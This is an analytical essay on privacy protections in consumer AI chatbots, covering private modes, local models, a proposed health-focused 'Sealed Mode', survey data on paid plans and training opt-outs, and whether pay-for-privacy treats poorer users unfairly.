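Private Processing protects only the requests that Meta sends through it. In WhatsApp, a user taps an icon inside the normal Meta AI conversation to start Incognito Chat, where Meta shouldn't be able to read what they type. If they forget to switch, Meta's usual rules apply. Webwise, an Irish internet safety site, notes that the normal assistant advises people not to share sensitive information.

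The technology isn't inherently limited to WhatsApp. Meta's paper says it could be useful in other products, and the company has already brought Incognito Chat to the Meta AI app. But Meta uses ordinary chats to improve its models and choose advertisements, and it could do neither with chats it couldn't read. Agents like Muse are also harder to protect in practice, because they have to pass information to airlines, shops and email services outside the protected servers' control.

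### Proton's Lumo and models at home

Lumo, Proton's assistant, applies its protections throughout instead of in one mode. *Which AI can you trust with what you type?*, a comparison by the University of Pittsburgh campus group Digital Rights at Pitt, last reviewed Lumo in July 2026. Proton keeps no server logs, doesn't train on chats and shows no advertisements. Individuals get these terms with the ordinary consumer service and don't need a business account.

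Proton also encrypts saved conversations so that only the user can open them. This protects the history from employees and from anyone who steals the database, but Lumo still has to read each new question to answer it. Lumo therefore belongs with the services that identify their users and pledge not to train on their conversations, rather than with Apple's system, whose software outsiders can check. By not training on conversations, Proton also gives up the data that Anthropic said it needed to improve its models.

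Proton's encryption protects users more than a promise not to train on their chats. Euria, a competitor from the Swiss company Infomaniak, also makes that promise, but Infomaniak is technically able to open the chats.

DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address and other identifying details before passing a question to a model provider, which can still read the question itself. The provider's contract forbids training on the question and limits storage to 30 days. This works well for a question about tax rates, but if a man asking about his headaches describes his family, those details could still identify him.

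People who don't want to trust any company can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run these models on an ordinary computer. Digital Rights at Pitt warns that models small enough for a laptop are weaker than the leading ones and that stronger models need a powerful graphics processor.

Most of the cost is memory. If the user compresses a model to about half a byte for each of its weights, which is common, the memory it needs just to load is easy to estimate:

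| Size of model | Memory for the weights | Where it might run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | A powerful desktop or high-memory laptop |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | A server, or several machines together |

Someone who already owns a suitable laptop pays only for electricity to run a model locally. Buying a $2,000 machine just for this costs as much as 100 months of ChatGPT Plus, probably for a weaker assistant. If the user asks about headaches, a weaker model might miss a warning sign that a better one would catch, which could matter more than privacy.

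Digital Rights at Pitt also slightly overstates the case when it says a local model leaves nothing to subpoena or leak. A local model leaves nothing with a provider, but the program running it may save conversations on the computer. The agents who searched Heppner's home could have found chats with a local model as easily as chats with Claude.

### The Sealed Mode proposal

Christakis wants the big assistants to offer strong protection where people need it most. His Sealed Mode would be a clearly labelled part of the normal app, starting with health and wellbeing, and would apply six rules by default:

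- The provider doesn't use the conversations for training, with narrow safety exceptions that it defines in advance.
- Personalisation stays inside the mode. With the user's permission, the assistant could keep a health profile of conditions, medicines and allergies, which the user could view and delete.
- The mode shows no advertisements, and the provider doesn't use its conversations to select advertisements elsewhere.
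- The provider deletes conversations quickly and keeps only short security logs.
- Staff don't read random samples. A person sees a conversation only in exceptional cases that meet written criteria.
- The provider restricts which employees can get access, records each time they do, and has outsiders review the records regularly.

He would add encryption and, where possible, confidential computing, so that users don't have to rely on these rules alone. The result would differ from the private modes that already exist:

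| | ChatGPT's Temporary Chat | WhatsApp's Incognito Chat | Sealed Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any conversation | Any conversation | Health first, perhaps legal questions and crises later |
| Copy on the provider's servers | Up to 30 days | None after the session | A short period for security |
| Can staff read it? | Possibly, for safety | Meta's design is meant to prevent it | Only in exceptional cases |
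| Can the user continue later? | Only by saving it as an ordinary chat | No | Yes, with a separate health profile |

The best argument for a new mode is continuity. An assistant that forgets which tablets a person takes may give worse advice, but people who want it to remember currently usually have to store that information in their general account.

Christakis leaves open who would check that providers follow the rules. A company could declare its own compliance, which would be quick but hard to verify. It could also seek certification under a technical standard, or a data protection authority could award an official seal, perhaps under the GDPR's certification rules. He insists only that someone independent can check. An official seal would probably suit this proposal best, because a phone can verify what software a server runs, but not whether a company follows its written criteria for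 letting staff read a chat.

### Would it work?

The first objection is that sealed conversations would bring in no advertising revenue or training data, and that the extra protection could make the assistant slower or more expensive to run. Christakis accepts that there may be trade-offs, including in model quality, but says providers should state them openly.

Apple and Meta evidently consider their systems affordable. But Apple makes money from devices and Meta from advertising elsewhere in its apps, so their decisions don't show what a company that depends on subscriptions could afford. OpenAI could limit the number of sealed messages, just as it already limits messages for free users who refuse advertisements. If it charged for sealed messages instead, it would create the paid privacy tier that its consumer plans mostly lack.

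Safety monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said that Incognito Chat steers people towards help, refuses harmful requests and can eventually stop responding. Meta's system can classify messages inside the protected environment, but its design keeps the results from Meta. The assistant can therefore refuse a dangerous question without anyone at Meta learning that someone asked it. The assistant also can't connect that question with one from an earlier session, and Anthropic says it needs to make such connections to catch some attacks.

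Christakis would limit Sealed Mode to health topics, run automatic checks for serious danger and occasionally allow a person to step in. Human intervention conflicts with a server that no employee can read. A provider could resolve this by programming the protected software to release a conversation only under certain conditions, and publishing the software so outsiders can see those conditions. That would be less private than Apple's design, but it would give the provider some way to respond when a user seems to be in immediate danger.

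The provider of a health mode would also have to decide what counts as health. Users would open the mode themselves, so the provider wouldn't need to guess which of millions of ordinary chats are sensitive. But people forget to open it, and conversations change subject. The man starts with his symptoms, mentions that he can't afford a specialist, and then asks how to tell his wife. If Sealed Mode sends his message about money back to the ordinary assistant, that message may reveal what he wanted to keep private.

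A broad definition would solve most of that problem, since money and family worries often come with an illness. It would also protect a few unrelated conversations, such as chats about holiday budgets, but that seems a minor drawback. Apple avoids the problem by giving every request to Private Cloud Compute the same protection.

### Could the leading assistants do the same?

The simplest improvement is to not train on individuals' chats by default. This needs no special hardware, and Anthropic did it until 2025, so the reason individuals don't get this protection isn't technical.

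Keeping the provider from reading chats at all is much harder. Apple's move to Google's cloud is the best evidence that it can work with large models. Models built with Gemini technology now run there on servers designed so that neither company can read users' questions.

This doesn't show that the strongest version of Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude could run this way without losing speed or features. A model built with Gemini technology isn't necessarily as good as Google's best, and Apple still plans to limit use. WhatsApp offers some evidence about scale. In a June 2026 conference talk, Hui and colleagues at Meta (2026) described Private Processing as one of the first large uses of confidential computing. But Meta's most private chat still lacks images and memory.

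The monitoring problem is also hardest to solve for the most capable models. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing relies on storage that the customer controls, which most individuals don't have. To offer them something similar, a provider would have to hold their conversations temporarily in a protected environment and persuade them that only the alerts could leave it.

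## Who pays, who opts out and who knows the difference

About 3 per cent of American households were paying for an AI service in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The figure is based on card and bank payments by the bank's own customers to companies the institute had identified as AI providers. The median paying household spent $20, the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus.

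The number of paying households was 38 per cent above its 2024 average. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported that about 10 per cent more households were paying than a year earlier, but the bank's report gives roughly that figure as the growth in median spending.

The bank's count leaves out people who bank elsewhere and subscriptions that employers pay for. It probably also misses some subscriptions bought through an app store. PNC, another bank, put the share of paying households at about 2 per cent, many of them upper-income, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

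Consumer Edge, which analyses card spending, found that about 5 per cent of American cardholders in its top income group ($150,000 or more) paid for at least one AI service in the first quarter of 2026, compared with roughly 2.4 to 3.7 per cent in the lower groups. The share who paid had roughly doubled in every group within a year, but the gap between the top and bottom groups had grown from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Both Consumer Edge and Bank of America found that younger people were more likely to pay.

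Paid and free plans differ mostly in features and advertising, because paying doesn't change whether the main consumer plans use conversations for training by default. Even in the top income group, about 95 per cent of cardholders don't pay for an assistant.

All these figures are American. Donner's *Is Compute the New Airtime?* argues that AI companies may soon run out of people who can pay for a monthly subscription with a credit card, and that many others will ration their use as they already ration mobile data. It does not estimate how many people this affects.

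### Accounts through work

A commercial account does change the training default, so access through an employer matters more here than a personal subscription. In an Ipsos (2026) poll of Americans who had used AI for work in the past week, a third had used only a service from their employer, and 11 per cent had used both an employer's service and a personal one. Half had used their own subscription or a free service, which normally means consumer terms.

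Ipsos drew its 2,021 respondents from a nationally representative panel, but only 373 answered this question, so each figure could easily be off by five points. The question also didn't cover which plan the employer had bought, and some plans, such as Claude Pro, come with consumer terms.

Better-paid people are probably more likely to have a commercial account. Brookings, an American think tank, found that about one in five people used AI professionally, and that the share rose sharply with education and income. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 employees and found that by early 2026 just over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among non-managers. Both studies measured use rather than account type, so they support the link only indirectly.

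PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, a trade press article, reports that 78 per cent of consumers whose employer gives them an AI platform also use it for personal tasks. The commercial default then applies to their personal questions too, though their employer may be able to read them.

Donner notes that some university students also get access through their institution's licence, though he doesn't say how many.

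### What users believe about their chats

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. About 15 per cent had a paid plan. The sample had higher shares of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole.

Eighty-two per cent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35 per cent had discussed their finances. Few of them can have been counting on confidentiality, because average agreement that their chats would stay private was only 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

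The researchers also asked what people would give a chatbot access to in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On average, respondents refused to share their email, search history or devices, but they leaned towards sharing their chatbot history, averaging 61 out of 100. The company that runs a chatbot already has those chats, so respondents may have seen the offer as $200 for nothing, rather than placing little value on the privacy of their chats. Asking what people would pay to keep their chats out of training would be a better test, but the survey didn't include that question.

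In the experimental part, each person rated how appropriate it would be to share their ChatGPT conversations in 30 short scenarios. Seven details varied at random, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had agreed. Respondents rated sharing for AI training no differently from sharing for advertising or medical assessment. Sharing they hadn't been told about scored only about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than sharing they had been asked about in advance.

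Respondents rated uses they were told about without being asked about the same as uses they were asked about. This would give AI companies only a weak defence of a clearly announced opt-out default, because respondents disliked most of these uses whatever the details. The average rating across all the scenarios was only 38 out of 100.

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice* and found that few felt well informed about privacy. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.3 for feeling informed and 2.4 for reading the policies. They recruited through social media and their own contacts, and 84 per cent of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public may well know less.

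In the same survey, 41 per cent said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The share of people who actually opt out of training seems to be much smaller.

### How many people opt out

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 regular users in the UK what they had done to protect their privacy. Only 15 had opted out of training, and 61 had known before the survey that they could. If everyone who opted out was among those 61, the sample divides like this:

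| Position | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know they could opt out | 150 | 71% |
| Knew, but hadn't opted out | 46 | 22% |
| Had opted out | 15 | 7% |

The paper gives the middle group as 41 people but also as three-quarters of the 61 who knew. That would be about 46, so 41 looks like a misprint.

Someone who can't afford a subscription could be in any of these rows, because opting out is free. A cheaper ChatGPT Plus wouldn't change the training default for the 150 people who had never heard of the setting, but telling them about it might lead them to change it.

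Many of them might still leave it alone. About three-quarters of the whole sample were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies using chats to train models, and a similar share had already heard that this happened. These results suggest that some people who share their chats have not been tricked into it.

It is also unclear how many people understood what they were accepting. More than a third thought opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their data. People's concern also depended on how their data would be used. Just over half were quite or very concerned about a company selling insights from health chats to advertisers, and 59 per cent about financial predictions reaching credit agencies.

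Some people who know about the setting have given up. One UK participant wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Others may object to training but want to keep their saved Gemini history, or they may use Meta AI in the United States, where there is no general opt-out. The 46 people in the middle row therefore can't all be counted as satisfied.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, argues that companies make opting out complex in order to discourage it. Google's arrangement fits that description better than the single switches in ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the UK sample, though, didn't know they could opt out, so complexity had not yet become a problem for them.

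### Why the default matters so much

A small laboratory study shows how easily people miss a setting. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose privacy controls were under the profile icon, as in ChatGPT. None looked for the controls. When the researchers added a panel showing the training and memory settings, eight people explored them and five used at least one.

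That study changed how visible the settings were but not the default. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein varied the default in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), an online experiment about organ donation. The share of donors was 42 per cent when people had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent when there was no default. Everyone could change the answer with a click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

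Organ donation is a very different question from AI training, so the effect may not be the same size. But the experiment shows why a company can't treat a low opt-out rate as proof that its users agree to training. To find out whether they do, it would need to ask some users without a default and compare their answers with those of users who had one. Anthropic asked all its existing users in 2025, but with the training switch already on.

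Better explanations would probably help, but people also have to believe them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, showed descriptions of privacy controls to 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. The option to delete conversations increased their willingness to use a chatbot more than a training opt-out did. Participants struggled to understand how the opt-out worked, and they often doubted that the controls would do what the companies promised. Turning training off by default would at least protect people who don't understand the setting, though it wouldn't persuade people who doubt that the controls work.

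### What people leave out

Some users protect themselves by telling the assistant less. In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, 27 per cent said they had removed sensitive information from their prompts, and 21 per cent were not at all willing to share health information when it was relevant to the task. In the American survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 70 per cent were uncomfortable sharing medical information with a chatbot.

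People may disguise personal information less often than they report. In the laboratory study, nobody did so until the panel offered to help. But the participants were completing set tasks, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own secrets.

Leaving things out can make the answer worse. If the man with the headaches doesn't mention that he can't afford a specialist until next month, the assistant may just tell him to see one. Six people in the UK survey said cleaned-up prompts gave them less relevant replies, and one called the answers "too generic". These comments make the problem plausible, but none of these studies compared the quality of advice with and without the missing facts.

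### Do poorer users get less privacy?

The best evidence that they do is which assistants people use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, pooled three national surveys from March and April 2026 and compared the household incomes of each assistant's weekly users. The last column lists the opt-outs Engadget described in the autumn.

| Assistant | Weekly users surveyed | Household income under $50,000 | Household income of $100,000 or more | Can Americans opt out of training? |
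|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 6% | 80% | Yes |
| Copilot | 590 | 15% | 64% | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 17% | 60% | Yes |
| Grok | 221 | 22% | 56% | Yes |
| Gemini | 1,105 | 20% | 56% | Yes, but new chats aren't saved |
| Meta AI | 359 | 32% | 37% | No general opt-out |
| All American adults | | 24% | 50% | |

Meta AI has the largest share of poorer users and the weakest training controls. The gap between its share of poorer users and Claude's is far too big to be due to chance, even though only 201 Claude users took part. Price doesn't explain the difference in controls, since Claude and ChatGPT also have free plans. Meta AI is built into apps people already have, which may be why it reaches people the others don't.

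This evidence is limited. People could name more than one assistant, and Epoch AI didn't ask what they discussed with each. Someone might use Meta AI for recipes and take medical questions to ChatGPT or to Meta's Incognito Chat. Most of Claude's richer users will also have training turned on if they keep the default as often as the people in the UK survey did.

The evidence on who opts out is weaker. Malki and colleagues found that education and using AI for work both predicted opting out, but only 15 people in their study had done so, and they didn't test income as a predictor.

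Poorer Americans therefore seem more likely to use an assistant that gives them no general way to refuse training, and less likely to have a commercial account through work. They are also less likely to pay for a subscription, but that matters mainly for advertising. None of these studies recorded income, account type and current training setting for the same people, so they can't show whose chats are used for training. The providers are better placed to find out, because they can see how many accounts on each plan have the setting switched off.

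## Does selling privacy deny people equal service?

Whether it is unfair for poorer people to get weaker privacy from AI assistants depends on whether privacy is an extra that companies may charge for, like a faster model, or something everyone should get no matter what they pay. It also depends on what "equal service" means for people who use the same model under different contracts.

### Should privacy depend on income?

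In *Paying for Privacy and the Personal Data Economy*, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy (2017) describes two ways of charging for privacy. A company can sell a more private product at a higher price or, as AT&T did, give a discount to customers who accept tracking. She argues that both leave people with little money less protected. When she wrote, an iPhone cost between $399 and $1,149, while a $60 Android phone on sale at Amazon was secretly sending its users' data to China. She also quotes a campaigner who pointed out that a struggling family might have to weigh AT&T's $29 charge against groceries or the fare to work.

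Elvy's argument works well against AT&T but less well against ChatGPT, where training is on by default even on the most expensive individual plan and anyone can turn it off for free. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, draws a similar lesson from one of her later articles, which is that under American law people can be "the product" however much they pay, if the company's privacy policy allows it. Advertising fits her argument better, since Plus subscribers pay $20 a month to avoid ads without losing features.

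The same loss of privacy can also do more harm to a poorer person. In *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017) use a national telephone survey that included extra low-income adults to argue that poor Americans face more surveillance than other people and have more to lose from it, for instance when an employer or a college judges them by their data. Poor Americans also rely more on phones for internet access and take fewer steps to protect themselves. If that pattern holds for chatbots, poor users will benefit least from a free privacy switch, even though they need it most. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show who opts out of training.

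Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that societies distribute different goods for different reasons, such as medical care according to need, and that wealth shouldn't give people an advantage in getting all of them. On this view, a chance to ask about frightening symptoms in confidence might belong with medical care. But his argument depends on what a good means to the people who share it, and that isn't settled for chatbots. Most of the American ChatGPT users surveyed in 2025 called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet few seemed to expect theirs to stay private.

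In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz worries about markets in which people know too little to choose well or bargain from desperation, and about markets that cause extreme harm to individuals or society. Exchanging chats for a service raises the concern about knowledge, since most of the regular users surveyed in the UK didn't know they could opt out of training. Some people also bargain from desperation, including the man with the headaches, who can't afford a specialist until next month. Training on one chat is unlikely to cause extreme harm. Satz's concerns therefore give a better reason to change the default, or at least to tell people about it, than to ban every paid privacy feature.

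### Are these just product versions?

Companies often sell several versions of a product, and sometimes deliberately make the cheap one worse so that people who can afford more will buy the better one. Economists call the worse version a damaged good. Selling it can let a company serve people who would otherwise get nothing.

A rule requiring the best privacy for everyone might make assistants too expensive for some people. Regulation of American airlines once had a similar effect. It led to high fares and luxuries such as lobster dinners, which every passenger had to pay for. After deregulation, the lobster dinners disappeared, but fares fell and many more people could fly.

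The airline comparison has two weaknesses. Economy passengers know they won't get lobster, but many chatbot users don't know that companies train on their chats or that they can refuse. A passenger's dinner also affects nobody else, whereas the man with the headaches told the chatbot about his wife and her mother. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic each use the same training default for all their individual plans, so versioning can't explain that default.

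Some people would happily give up privacy for a lower price, and a ban on such deals would take that choice away. Doug Brake of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made this argument in defence of broadband discounts. Other supporters said that customers could judge the trade for themselves and that discounts could help people on different incomes. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of low-income respondents said they would accept a free loyalty card that let a shop track their purchases and sell the data.

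Elvy sees that result as a warning, because people who are short of money have more reason to accept. A ban would protect these shoppers' data but take away their discount. What the data reveals matters too. In another Pew survey she cites, 55 per cent said it was unacceptable for a company to offer lower energy bills in return for data about what they did at home. A conversation about symptoms or debts seems closer to that household data than to a shopping list.

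*Selling Your Data Without Selling Your Soul*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute paper by Berg and Davidson, proposes giving people property rights over their personal information so that they could control it and earn money from it. Companies would at least have to ask permission. But judging by Google's reported discount for developers who share data, the man with the headaches might earn less than a dollar a month from ordinary use.

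He would also be selling information about other people. Elvy raises the same problem for children. If a company paid a parent $100 a month to track the whole household, the child's privacy would depend on whether the parent accepted, and a parent who couldn't pay the electricity bill would find it harder to refuse.

A better defence of the assistants is that opting out is often free, which largely answers the complaint about price for anyone who knows about the opt-out setting in ChatGPT or Claude. But finding out about it takes time and some confidence with legal language. Gilman (2020) cites an estimate that a person would need 25 days to read all the privacy policies they come across in a year. She also notes that people with less education, who are more likely to have low incomes, more often believe wrongly that a privacy policy means a company will keep their data confidential.

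Business customers also have duties to other people, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, but that is no reason to deny individuals the same promise by default.

### Who supplies the training data?

A bank can use a model improved partly by its customers' personal chats while keeping its own chats out of training. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026), an article from a market-research firm, warns that this could create two classes of users: professionals with legal and technical protection, and consumers whom companies treat as a source of data.

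Privacy protection is also unequal among businesses. In S&P Global's survey, 40 per cent of multinational organisations used contracts to limit what their AI suppliers could collect and train on, compared with 27 per cent of local and national ones. A corner shop that buys a consumer plan may have no better protection than individual consumers.

Businesses would reply that they pay for the service with money. Their fees help to fund free plans, and individuals also benefit when their chats improve a model. Whether individuals get a fair deal depends on how much they give up and what they receive. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has proposed a measure called "return on data", the usefulness of a service divided by the data a person supplies, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Concept of "Return on Data"*. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a chatbot, because it is practically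 impossible to isolate what any one conversation adds to a model. It is still useful for comparing users:

- A free user supplies chats and pays nothing.
- A Plus subscriber supplies chats by default and pays $240 a year, though for more features.
- A free user who opts out supplies no ordinary chats for training and uses the same models.

By this measure, the person who opts out gets the best deal, but if everyone opted out, nobody would get whatever improvement the chats bring. That is a reasonable argument for asking people to contribute, but it applies to businesses too. A hospital has to protect its patients' records, but a bank's programmer who asks how to sort a list of numbers isn't revealing anyone's secrets. OpenAI already lets some API customers choose which projects to share, so a business could contribute harmless material and withhold the rest.

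OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this guiltshaming because it presents the company's interest as a social duty and makes refusal look selfish. The appeal would be more convincing if OpenAI also turned the switch on by default for businesses, since they benefit from the improvements too.

### How a privacy rule could hurt poorer users

Companies might respond to a privacy rule in ways that leave poorer users worse off. In *Distributional Consequences of Privacy Regulation on Platforms*, Casner and Leisten (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. They are economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the views in the paper are their own.

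They model a single media company that offers a free version with advertisements and a subscription without them. A free user gets a benefit of V − ηa, where V is the value of the content, a is the amount of advertising and η (eta) is how much that person minds it. A subscriber gets V − αp, where p is the price and α (alpha) is how much a dollar matters to that person. They assume that richer people mind advertising more, because they value their time more highly, and mind paying less. Richer people therefore subscribe, while poorer people choose the free version.

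A privacy rule has the following effects:

1. The company can't share as much data about its free users, so advertisers pay less to reach them.
2. Free users bring in less money, which makes subscribers more attractive to the company.
3. The company lowers the subscription price and shows more advertisements on the free version, so some people switch.
4. People who stay on the free version see more advertisements for the same content. Existing subscribers pay less for the same service.

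Because the poorest users mind ads least, the company can add them to the free version without driving these users away. They benefit less from the free version than before, but still more than they would from leaving.

Casner and Leisten give a numerical example in which the rule cuts what advertisers pay by about half. Their formulas produce these results, in arbitrary units:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
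|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' payment per unit of advertising | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Amount of advertising on the free version | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Subscription price | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Share of people on the free version | 64% | 47% |
| Benefit to the poorest person | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Benefit to the richest person | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The biggest losses fall on people somewhat better off than the poorest, who mind advertisements more but don't gain enough from the cheaper subscription.

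Whether the rule helps consumers overall depends on how we add up their gains and losses. Economists usually convert them into money. In this example, a dollar matters three times as much to the poorest person as to the richest, so the poorest person's loss is worth only 0.05 in money, while the richest person's gain is worth 0.19. The rule makes consumers as a whole better off in money terms, but worse off when Casner and Leisten adjust for how much a dollar matters to each person.

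They also test what happens if free users value the privacy the rule gives them. If that benefit outweighs the lost advertising income, the result reverses. The free version becomes more attractive, the company raises the subscription price, and the poorest users gain while the richest lose. If the benefit is smaller, the poorest may still gain, but people in the middle lose.

Another version adds a cheaper subscription with some advertisements, much like ChatGPT Go. After a privacy rule, the company shows more advertisements on the free and middle plans and lowers both subscription prices. Free users lose and top-plan subscribers gain. On the middle plan, poorer subscribers gain because the price cut matters more to them, while richer ones lose because they mind the extra advertisements more.

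For these reasons, Casner and Leisten prefer strict data security and limits on advertisers' conduct to a ban on collecting data. One of their suggestions is to let people block particular companies or types of company from receiving their data.

The model shows what could happen but doesn't test whether it has. It also assumes that there is only one company and that everyone uses one of its plans. If OpenAI showed many more advertisements, some free users would probably move to Gemini or Claude, which would limit how many it could show.

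### Does the model fit training?

In Casner and Leisten's model, only free users' data brings in money. But AI companies also train on paying individuals' chats, which changes the model's result.

Suppose each person's chats are worth $1 a month to the company on either plan, and a new law bans training on them. The company loses $1 a month for every user. Moving someone from the free plan to a subscription wouldn't recover that dollar, so as long as everyone keeps using one of the plans, the company has no new reason to change the subscription price or show more advertisements.

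If subscribers' chats were worth $3 and free users' chats $1, the company would earn an extra $2 from data each time a free user subscribed. A ban would remove that incentive to attract subscribers. Under the model, the subscription price would then rise and free users would see fewer advertisements, which would help poorer people. They would lose only if free users' chats were worth more than subscribers' chats. Subscribers probably use assistants more and for harder tasks, so their chats may well be worth more, although there are far more free users.

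Advertisers pay for each person they reach, whereas training on chats improves the assistant for everyone, including businesses. The economic model implies that if a ban made the assistant less useful, rich and poor consumers would lose the same proportion of their benefit. Businesses would lose too, even though they contributed no chats.

Casner and Leisten's warning still matters in one respect, because a company that lost valuable training data might try to recover the money by tightening the limits on its free plan, which would most affect people who couldn't afford to upgrade. But OpenAI gives free users who refuse training the same service as those who accept, and Anthropic offered a free plan before it trained on ordinary chats by default. This suggests that companies can offer free assistants without training on chats by default, though it doesn't show how tight the limits would be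 if they couldn't train on anyone's chats.

The model is therefore a better argument for caution about banning targeted advertising than for leaving training on by default.

### Three meanings of equal service

Suppose a woman with the same headaches and nausea as the man goes to a hospital, where a nurse types her question into the hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace. The man types his into a free ChatGPT account. The answers might be equally good, and any inequality would then be in what happens to the questions afterwards.

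| Meaning of equal service | Do they have it now? | What would change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical terms | No | The same contract for both |
| A shared minimum | Partly | No training by default for either |
| An equal real chance of protection | Only if the man knows about the switch | A clear question before he starts |

Identical terms would suit neither of them, even though they sound fair. The hospital may need to keep the woman's question with her medical records for years, and it decides how long. The man can delete his chat tonight. He wouldn't want an administrator to control his history, and a hospital couldn't work with an account designed for one person.

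American law doesn't require identical terms either. Gilman explains that health privacy law protects information that doctors and other providers collect, but not the same information once someone shares it elsewhere. She adds that no American anti-discrimination law treats poverty as a protected characteristic, so the man couldn't claim discrimination based only on being too poor to see a doctor.

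A shared minimum would still allow different contracts. The man and the woman already share some protections, since OpenAI doesn't show advertisements in conversations about health. But by default, it may train on his question and not on hers. A minimum that covered training would remove that difference without giving him the hospital's storage options or its lawyers.

The last meaning concerns whether the man could realistically get the protection he wants. In ChatGPT he can get it for free, but he has to know that the switch exists. His chances would be worse in Gemini, where he would lose his saved history if he refused training. If he lived in the United States, he could not get it in the ordinary Meta AI assistant, though he could use Incognito Chat for a new conversation. The woman has little choice either, since she depends on the hospital to buy the right product and on the nurse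 to use it.

A shared minimum of privacy is the best standard for sensitive conversations, because it protects people who don't know they need protection. People need only an equal and real chance to choose extras such as longer storage or personalised advertising, about which they reasonably disagree. By these standards, the assistants' main failure is that conversations are used for training by default, even on expensive consumer plans. Price does affect privacy in some cases, such as advertising on ChatGPT Go, but this inequality is less serious than making people pay to keep their symptoms out of training.

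### Worse answers and missing voices

The nurse can include everything relevant in her question because the hospital has a contract that covers patient information. The man may leave out some facts and get a less useful answer from the same model. He is also less likely to have someone who can spot a mistake, so a vague or wrong answer may do him more harm.

He can also lose features by protecting his privacy. He has to accept lower limits to avoid advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan, and he couldn't upload his hospital letter to WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. Researchers haven't yet measured how much these losses affect the quality of advice, but the losses fall mainly on people who can't or won't pay.

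Gilman and Green (2018) argue that too much privacy can be as harmful as too little for marginalised people who rarely appear in official or commercial data, because policymakers overlook them. Companies could overlook them too. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft says that training on a wider range of conversations helps Copilot serve regional languages and cultural references. If all speakers of a minority language refused to let their conversations be used for training, the assistant might stay worse in that language.

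This is a fair reason to want varied data, but training by default doesn't guarantee it. Poorer Americans are underrepresented among ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI can't learn about people who don't use ChatGPT by training on the chats of those who do. Casner and Leisten also cite research suggesting that aggressive data collection may drive away older and wealthier people, which would distort the sample further.

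The exemption for businesses also leaves gaps in the training data. If hospitals' questions are excluded, a company may see many chats from worried patients and few from the nurses who treat them. It could pay nurses to write or review examples. It could likewise pay speakers of a minority language to share conversations, which would fill the gap more reliably than using everyone's chats and hoping they include those speakers.

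### Opt-in, a legal minimum or a subsidy?

King and colleagues want the law to require companies to ask people before training on their chats. With opt-in, the man with the headaches would get the same training default as the hospital, without paying or finding a setting. Opt-in is also the simplest of the possible remedies to explain, and it needs no public spending.

Requiring users to opt in to training would mostly hurt companies, because they would have fewer chats to learn from. The size of the drop would depend on how companies asked, and nobody has published a test of this with a major assistant. Casner and Leisten cite evidence that richer people value privacy more. Poorer people might therefore still supply a larger share of the data, especially if companies paid for it, but they would at least have agreed to do so. Opt-in for training would not affect human review, advertising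 or how long providers keep chats.

A legal minimum could also include two protections that King and colleagues suggest, which are filtering personal information out of chats by default and never enrolling children in data collection automatically. Removing a user's health details before training protects that user, but it may also remove what would have taught the model to answer the next person with headaches. Filtering out names and identity numbers would remove much less useful information.

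How strict the minimum should be depends partly on how much people need the service. Elvy would ban discounts in exchange for data in industries people need to take part fully in the digital economy, such as broadband. She suggests companies could still sell privacy beyond a basic level for everyone, but warns that this could leave access unequal if the basic level is too low. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Principles for U.S. Privacy Legislation* go further and reject both pay-for-privacy terms and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

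It is too early to treat AI assistants exactly like broadband. In a representative survey reported by S&P Global, 54 per cent of American consumers had used generative AI, so nearly half were managing without it. That may change, particularly if employers and public services start to expect people to use these tools. The basic level of privacy already matters, because people use assistants for medical and financial questions.

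A minimum also needs someone to enforce it. When Gilman wrote in 2020, the FTC had only about 40 full-time employees working on privacy, and it could fine only companies that had broken an earlier settlement. A detailed law with so little enforcement might protect people less than a simple opt-in rule that journalists and users could check by opening a new account.

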